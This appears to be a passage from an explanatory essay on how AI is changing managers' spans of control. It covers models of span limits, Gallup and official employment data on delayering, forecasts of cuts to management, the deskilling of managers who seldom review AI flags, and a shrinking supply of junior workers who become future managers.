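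AI agents are now capable enough that the advanced case is probably the better guide to much office work. It is a less certain guide to a warehouse, because the theory covers knowing answers but not motivating a picker or dismissing one fairly. The theory also ranks people and AI on a single scale, but a manager can know something the program doesn't, such as that a picker's mother has died, without knowing more overall. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows people's and machines' knowledge to differ in kind. In that model, AI changes which problems a person handles but not how many. This result depends partly on the assumption that answering a request takes as long as doing the job.

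Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks how far spans can grow if some decisions always need a person. Each worker takes up a share c of a manager's time, so her maximum span is 1/c. AI reduces the routine part of c but not f, the part spent on consequential decisions:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share before AI, K is the amount of AI and γ is how well it saves time. If each worker takes up 10% of a manager's time, she can manage ten. If 4% of her time per worker goes on decisions that need her, no amount of AI will let her manage more than 25, but if no decisions need her, there is no limit to how many workers she could manage with enough AI.

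Farach assumes a value for f rather than measuring it. A firm can also lower f. If it cuts the time spent on these decisions to a tenth, as in the move from 20 minutes per flag to two, the limit rises from 25 workers to 250. A legal duty to have a human decide keeps f above zero, but f can still be very small if a signature is enough to meet that duty.

Other models differ on how firms reach wider spans. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that a firm's best span can narrow at first and widen only as automation improves. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives flatter firms with wider average spans, and finds that the pressure to replace people can peak at the middle levels. Flattening a firm with 1,000 front-line workers from three layers of managers to two would widen the span from ten to about 32 and cut the number of managers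 from 111 to about 33.

### What has changed so far

American managers have more people reporting to them, on average, than they used to. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup surveys in which the average rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013. Fortune (2026) wrote that the number had "nearly doubled", which Gallup's figures do not support.

The median team size, however, stayed at five or six. A minority of very large teams pulled up the average, and 13% of managers now have teams of 25 or more. Most of the rise in the average since 2013 had happened by 2024, and the surveys do not isolate the effect of AI.

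Gallup's research also gives some idea of the drawbacks of large teams. About seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged with their work, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest. This does not prove that the feedback engaged them, because happier employees may remember their feedback more fondly. Harter recommends that managers spend 15 to 30 minutes a week with each person. That takes three to six hours for a team of 12 but between six and 13 for a team of 25, and the typical manager already spends 40% of the week on non-managerial work.

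Official statistics show no collapse in management jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*, 31.3 million Americans worked in management, business and financial occupations in the third quarter of 2026. That was 0.6% more than a year earlier, although total employment fell by 0.4%. The category also includes non-managers such as accountants, so the number of managers could still have fallen.

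Job titles can also mislead. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* summarises a Washington Post analysis of census data, in which management jobs kept growing while the number of supervisors, such as foremen and team leaders, fell from a peak around 2000. Part of the change came from firms relabelling supervisors as managers, sometimes to avoid paying overtime. The people close enough to hear a conveyor stop are mostly supervisors, and their numbers began falling long before modern AI.

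Other data point to fewer managers. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility*, a press release, cites an estimate by Live Data Technologies that managerial positions fell by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025. The press release is a weak source, but the estimate covers an earlier period than the official figures, so both could be right.

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used the online résumés of seven million employees to work out how many layers of hierarchy more than 3,100 American public companies had. The average was ten, and companies removed layers after adopting AI. Companies that adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, though, so AI may not be the cause. Companies with more layers also had better operating performance, despite higher administrative costs, so removing layers would not necessarily save money.

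*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examines software for planning and tracking shared work. Firms that adopted it later hired fewer managers per non-manager than other firms. The study attributes this to employees needing less supervision, rather than to each manager being able to supervise more people. If so, the software removes some management work without automating managers' decisions.

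None of these studies measures how many dismissals a manager reviews or how long each review takes. A firm could keep every manager and still halve the time they have for reviews.

### Announcements and forecasts

Press reports of a "Great Flattening" rely heavily on announcements and opinion surveys. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their companies had cut management layers the previous year. Employees may know that layers were cut but not why. Amazon, whose warehouses supply much of the evidence on algorithmic management, has publicly discussed having fewer managers, but Harter says the company's reasons are lower costs and simpler oversight.

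The United Nations University describes a large digital-payments company that cut its workforce by nearly 40%, abolished titles such as director and manager, and kept only two or three layers. This one example shows that such a structure is possible, but not that it lasts.

Forecasts are even weaker evidence. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. In it, 38% expected AI to mean fewer middle managers, 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders, and only 4% expected cuts among top executives. Executives decide on the cuts, so their expectations matter, but they may not be the best judges of which layer of management a company can do without.

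Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, argues in *AI agents need middle managers too* (2026) that when moving and reconciling a company's information becomes very cheap, the roles built to do it must change. Cheek likewise argues that companies added middle managers to pass information along. Lee's title suggests that managers still have a future, at least in charge of AI agents. But by December he was calling 40% "a very conservative estimate" of the jobs AI would take, according to *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026).

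Lee's argument is strong for a manager who compiles weekly reports for her boss, but weaker for one who knows why a picker was slow, because the company's systems never recorded that information. If a manager does both, losing the reporting work could give her more time to learn what slows workers down, or it could lead the firm to eliminate her position.

Checking AI's work can also take up the time that AI saves. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* describes managers who must find errors in AI-written work and coach their teams in using AI, while facing at least as much pressure to deliver as before. These accounts come from interviews and mostly concern written work, but a warehouse manager with a new queue of flags to review would probably have the same problem.

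### Managers who seldom decide

A manager who rarely makes decisions may get worse at making them. If she reviews 40 flags a month and one in ten is wrong, she comes across four mistakes a month. If the error rate falls to one in 100, she comes across one mistake every two and a half months and may not recognise it.

The loss would matter most if the software became less reliable, perhaps after a change in the warehouse's layout. Suppose she now catches 30% of wrong flags, down from 60%, and still reverses 5% of the right ones. If the software fell back to being right 90% of the time, her overrides would make decisions worse, like those of the hasty reviewer in the earlier example, even though the firm had kept her for such emergencies.

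There is little direct evidence that this happens to managers of people. Two of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447 had mostly watched automation fly, but flying takes physical skill as well as judgement. Human Resources Director's *AI is quietly killing the job that made you a leader* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, asks how anyone who has never done the hard work of contract law could oversee a clerk, human or AI, who drafts contracts. It also includes a law firm partner's account of senior lawyers who worry that juniors are handing their thinking to AI. Neither Walsh nor the partner measured a loss of skill.

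Software could probably also coach new managers by giving them feedback. Call-centre recruits who got feedback from an AI made fewer mistakes within a month. A firm could also have managers practise on old cases whose outcomes it knows, much as airlines train pilots in simulators. This practice takes paid time, so it is likely to be among the first things firms cut when budgets are tight.

### Where the next managers would come from

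Today's managers learned much of their judgement in junior jobs, and AI may be reducing the number of those jobs in some occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering between 3.5 and five million full-time employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

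Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were largest where people used AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. That pattern would barely reduce the supply of managers now but could leave a shortage in ten years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Evidence from other places is mixed, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found effects smaller than 1% in Denmark.

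The jobs exposed to AI include software development and customer service, and a call-centre manager may well have started out answering calls. A warehouse manager is more likely to have been a picker and then a team leader. AI that writes code does not remove those jobs, though robots might. The bigger risk in a warehouse is that team leaders keep their jobs but no longer decide anything, because a program fills the rota, assigns pickers and proposes warnings.

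Walsh suggests that some businesses may have to pay people to do work that AI could do more efficiently, as an investment in their skills. A firm that does so risks losing the managers it trains to rivals. If enough firms hire experienced managers rather than train their own, there will be a shortage, even if all of those firms still want a capable person in charge.
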